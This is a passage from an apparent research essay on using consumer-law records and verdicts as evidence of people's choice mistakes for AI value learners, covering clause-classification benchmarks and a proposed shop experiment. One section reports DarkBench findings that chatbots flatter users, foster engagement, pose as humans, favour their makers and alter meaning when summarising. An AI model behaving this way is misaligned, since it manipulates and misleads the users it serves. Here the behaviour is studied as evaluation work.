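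Some labels bear more directly on whether the user made a choice. One CLAUDETTE category covers clauses that bind people merely because they use a website, and someone who never saw the terms has not chosen to accept them. The legal reasons that Ruggeri and colleagues added can also help. One of them, that the company can end the contract without stating the grounds, is a fact the user would need to judge the deal. But neither the category nor the reasons show what the user would have done with the missing information.

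Most enforcement decisions describe only what the company did. The Amazon settlement is a rare exception because its usage limit also relates to what customers wanted.

### How well models predict the labels

If a computer could label clauses reliably, researchers would need less labeling by lawyers, which costs €29 a clause. The usual score for such systems is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged clauses that are unfair, with recall, the share of unfair clauses that the system flags. A perfect system scores 1. In 2019 the best system Lippi and colleagues tried scored 0.81 on their main corpus and 0.74 on the ten extra contracts. In 2024 the best score on the full AGB-DE test was 0.35.

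In *Text to Trust*, Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025) further trained BERT, a small language model, on the CLAUDETTE labels. It scored 0.89, while OpenAI models given only instructions scored between 0.44 and 0.58. The OpenAI models found about nine in ten unfair clauses but also flagged many fair ones.

Most of this gap comes from the tests. The published figures imply that about half the clauses in BERT's test were unfair, compared with 11% in the other. BERT caught 89% of unfair clauses and wrongly flagged about 11.5% of fair ones. If only 11% of clauses were unfair, its precision would be

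(0.11 × 0.89) / (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.89 × 0.115) = 49%.

That gives an F1 of about 0.63, only slightly above the best of the OpenAI models.

The most recent scores are from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (September 2026). Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues tested two open models and Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. They first had each model flag any clause it gave a probability above 50%, then used training examples to choose better thresholds.

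| Model | UNFAIR-ToS, 50% threshold | UNFAIR-ToS, tuned | AGB-DE, 50% threshold | AGB-DE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On the English terms, Jev nearly always gave unfair sentences higher probabilities than fair ones, so its main fault was flagging sentences too readily. Tuning could not fix its performance on the German clauses, because given a void clause and a valid one, it would rate the void one as more suspicious only 78% of the time. All three models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and none is among the strongest now available. A leading model might do far better, but even a perfect score would only mean that it could predict what consumer lawyers think of a clause.

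### Testing chatbots for dark patterns

A shopping assistant that learns what someone wants could also use that knowledge to manipulate her. DarkBench tests chatbots for this kind of behaviour. Kran and colleagues wrote some prompts by hand, had language models produce more, and ended up with 660 designed to provoke six kinds of misconduct:

- favouring the products of the chatbot's maker
- befriending users to keep them coming back
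- telling users what they want to hear
- posing as a person
- producing harmful material
- "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it

They tried the prompts on 14 models from 2023 and 2024, and three language models judged the replies. On average, 48% of conversations contained a dark pattern, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattery of users' opinions was the least common, at 13%. These models are now old, and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour will produce more of it than ordinary conversation does.

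DarkBench would be useful for checking an assistant's conduct, but it is a poor source of labels for users' mistakes. A user who asks a chatbot for a false news story and receives one has got what he wanted, yet DarkBench counts this as a dark pattern because the story is harmful. Similarly, a user may know that a chatbot isn't human and still enjoy its friendly manner.

### From a rule to a record

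Someone would have to translate each rule or verdict into a statement about a choice before a value learner could use it. It would be enough to record the situation, what the person chose, the fact that triggers the rule, the legal response, and how strong the rule is as evidence that the choice was a mistake. The table shows three examples.

| | Pots and pans | Car signed over under threat | Filled milk |
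|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | An hour at home with an uninvited salesman | A man faces violence if he refuses | A clearly labelled tin in a shop in 1930 |
| Choice | To sign for $450 | To sign | To buy it instead of ordinary milk |
| Trigger | The sale took place at her home | The threat | Vegetable oil in place of butterfat |
| Legal response | Three days to cancel | Courts will not enforce the contract | A ban on shipping it between states |
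| Strength | Moderate | None | Weak |

Strength here means how much more likely the rule would be if such choices were often mistakes than if they rarely were. Courts would refuse to enforce a contract signed under threat in either case, so the second record is no evidence of a mistake. Recording the trigger separately from the legal response could keep a value learner from treating every unenforceable contract as a mistake. Some cases need more than one record. Ora Lee Williams's case needs one for the stereo and another for the clause in her contract.

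The record does not include what the buyer wants, because the law rarely contains that information. It has to come from her other choices. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to infer it. They describe a choice by the options available and the conditions under which the buyer chose, such as how a seller presented the options. Roughly, they count one option as better for her than another if she never picks the second when the first is available.

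The woman in Heise's example keeps her $450 when someone asks her with no salesman present, and spends it when the salesman is in her living room. By this test neither option is better for her. But Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices made under a particular condition if there were independent evidence that people misunderstand their options under that condition. If we set aside the choice she made in front of the salesman, only her choice to keep the money remains, so by the test keeping it is better for her.

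Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this evidence can't come from her choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel looked to psychology and neuroscience for it, and legal records could be another source. The records would also let a value learner give a suspect choice less weight, in proportion to the strength of the rule, instead of discarding it.

### Updating on a cooling-off rule

Suppose a value learner starts with even odds on whether mistakes are common or rare among people who buy from doorstep salesmen. It then learns that a legislature has adopted a cooling-off period. If the legislature would do this with a probability of 80% when mistakes are common and 30% when they are rare, the probability that they are common rises to

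(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

Now suppose that local shopkeepers lobbied for the rule, and that their efforts raise the 30% to 60%. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%.

These are probabilities that mistakes are common, which is different from the probability that this particular woman made one. To get from one to the other, the learner has to know how common "common" is. Say that 60% of doorstep buyers are mistaken in the first case and 10% in the second. Before learning about the rule, it would put the chance that she made a mistake at 35%. Afterwards the chance would be

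(0.73 × 60%) + (0.27 × 10%) = 46%,

or 39% if the shopkeepers had lobbied. Even a rule that is fairly good evidence leaves it slightly more likely than not that she wanted the pans.

If a second legislature independently adopted the same rule, the probability that mistakes are common would rise from 73% to 88%. The probability should barely change if the second legislature copied the first.

### Where the records would mislead

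Most disputes never reach a court. Steging and Zbiegień studied the effect of missing verdicts using fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of seven judges decides most of these cases, and only a few go on to the 17 judges of the Grand Chamber. The data included 5,902 panel judgments and 191 Grand Chamber judgments. Because they wanted a model that predicted Grand Chamber rulings, the researchers treated the correct label for every panel case as unknown.

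They compared nine ways of handling the cases with unknown labels. One kept the panel's verdict, another dropped those cases, and a third copied the verdict from the most similar Grand Chamber case. The table compares the first two on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Score on Grand Chamber cases | Score on panel cases |
|---|---|---|
| Panel verdicts kept | −5 | 14 |
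| Grand Chamber cases only | 19 | 0 |

These results show that the choice of method changes what the model learns, but the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, too few to show which method is better. Each method also rests on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

One of the nine methods gives extra weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. Suppose one in ten well-off buyers sues over a given complaint, but only one in a hundred poor buyers with the same complaint does. The learner could give each poor plaintiff ten times as much weight. This fails for groups who never sue, because they have no cases to weight. A better remedy is to survey a random sample of buyers, whether or not they complained. Lawyers can also assess clauses that nobody has challenged, as they did for AGB-DE, although that produces opinions instead of verdicts.

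A buyer's failure to cancel during a cooling-off period is also poor evidence that they approve of the purchase, because few buyers cancel even when they have made a mistake. It is better to contact buyers and ask whether they approve, as the Deakin researchers did with one of their groups, and to give almost no weight to cases where the buyer never replied.

Rules also differ from place to place, so an AI system that has to obey the law must know which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the people it affects live. The CLAUDETTE labels depend on this choice. One sentence in Dropbox's terms sent disputes to the courts of San Francisco County, and the annotators marked it as clearly unfair under EU law. They marked the next sentence, which exempted people whose own countries let them sue at home,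 as clearly fair. An American user may be bound by the first sentence without being covered by the exemption.

A value learner can combine the rules of several jurisdictions as evidence about mistakes, as long as it has a sensible estimate of what a missing rule means. For example, one state might have a cooling-off period and another might not. If legislatures adopt the rule with a probability of 80% when mistakes are common and 30% when they are rare, the missing rule is strong evidence that mistakes are rare, and the two states together lower the probability that mistakes are common from 50% to 43%. But legislatures ignore most problems. If the true probabilities of adoption are 8% and 3%, the state with the rule provides exactly as much evidence as before, while the missing rule provides almost none, and the probability that mistakes are common rises to 72%.

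Models can cite outdated rules. Until 2014, German sellers could not charge buyers for return postage after a withdrawal, at least on purchases over €40, but now buyers have to pay it. GPT-3.5, one of the models Braun and Matthes tested, still cited the old rule when it explained its verdict on a returns clause. They suspect that the model's training data contained more text about the old law than the new one. Verdicts also change over time. In the human rights data, the panels found a violation in 87% of cases before 2015 but in 70% from then on.

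The obvious remedy is to date every record and check it against current law, which is enough for an assistant that has to tell a user whether she must pay the postage. But an old rule loses value as evidence of mistakes only if the circumstances behind it have changed. German law, for instance, forbids "unreasonably long" payment deadlines, and Braun and Matthes note that what counts as unreasonable has changed since the 1970s, when letters and bank transfers took days.

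The most harmful failure would be to override the choices of people the rule was never meant for. GPT-3.5 made a small error of this kind when it flagged a clause as unfair to consumers because it sent disputes to the seller's local court. The clause applied only to merchants, for whom it was valid. When Braun and Matthes told the model to imagine that it was a merchant's lawyer, it gave the right answer. Recording exactly who and what triggers a rule would prevent some of these errors.

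It would not help a keen cook who buys her pans from a doorstep salesman, because her purchase fits the trigger. The remedy for her is to limit how the record is used. A shopping assistant that put the chance of a mistake at 46% could ask whether she still wants the pans and accept her answer. If it cancelled the order without asking, it would be wrong more often than right. Answering takes her a few seconds, but an assistant that asked about every purchase would itself be nagging her.

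### An experiment

If legal records contain information about mistakes, purchases that fit a legal trigger should be mistakes more often than similar purchases that don't. Researchers could test this by giving participants real money to spend in an online shop. The shop would show each person a random mixture of plain pages and pages with features that the law restricts, such as a hidden fee, a pre-ticked extra or a salesman on a video call who keeps pushing after the participant says no.

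A week later the researchers would contact every buyer, supply any fact the page had hidden, and offer a full refund. Keeping the product and returning it would each take one click, so inertia would not favour either. Suppose that buyers return 10% of ordinary purchases and 15% of those that fit a legal trigger. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about

16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05² = 700

purchases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here 0.125 is the average return rate and 0.05 is the gap.

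The researchers would then train three value learners to predict who asks for a refund. The first would be trained only on the purchases, the second on the purchases and the legal records, and the third on the same data as the second but with the legal triggers shuffled at random. If the second predicts no better than the third, the triggers have not improved its predictions. Each learner should be a simple statistical model, because a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of legal text and could not serve as the comparison without legal information.

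The researchers should test whether the second learner's lessons carry over to a kind of rule it has not seen. They could train it on hidden fees and pre-ticked boxes, then test it on pushy sales tactics. They should also include a few products, such as filled milk, that lawmakers restricted mainly to please a rival industry. Return rates for these products should be no higher than for ordinary ones, and a learner that correctly discounts rules that came from lobbying should predict that.

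The experiment assumes that the later, better-informed decision should count, but some participants might disagree. The researchers could ask everyone at the start which decision they would want an assistant to follow, and score the learners separately for participants who choose the earlier one.
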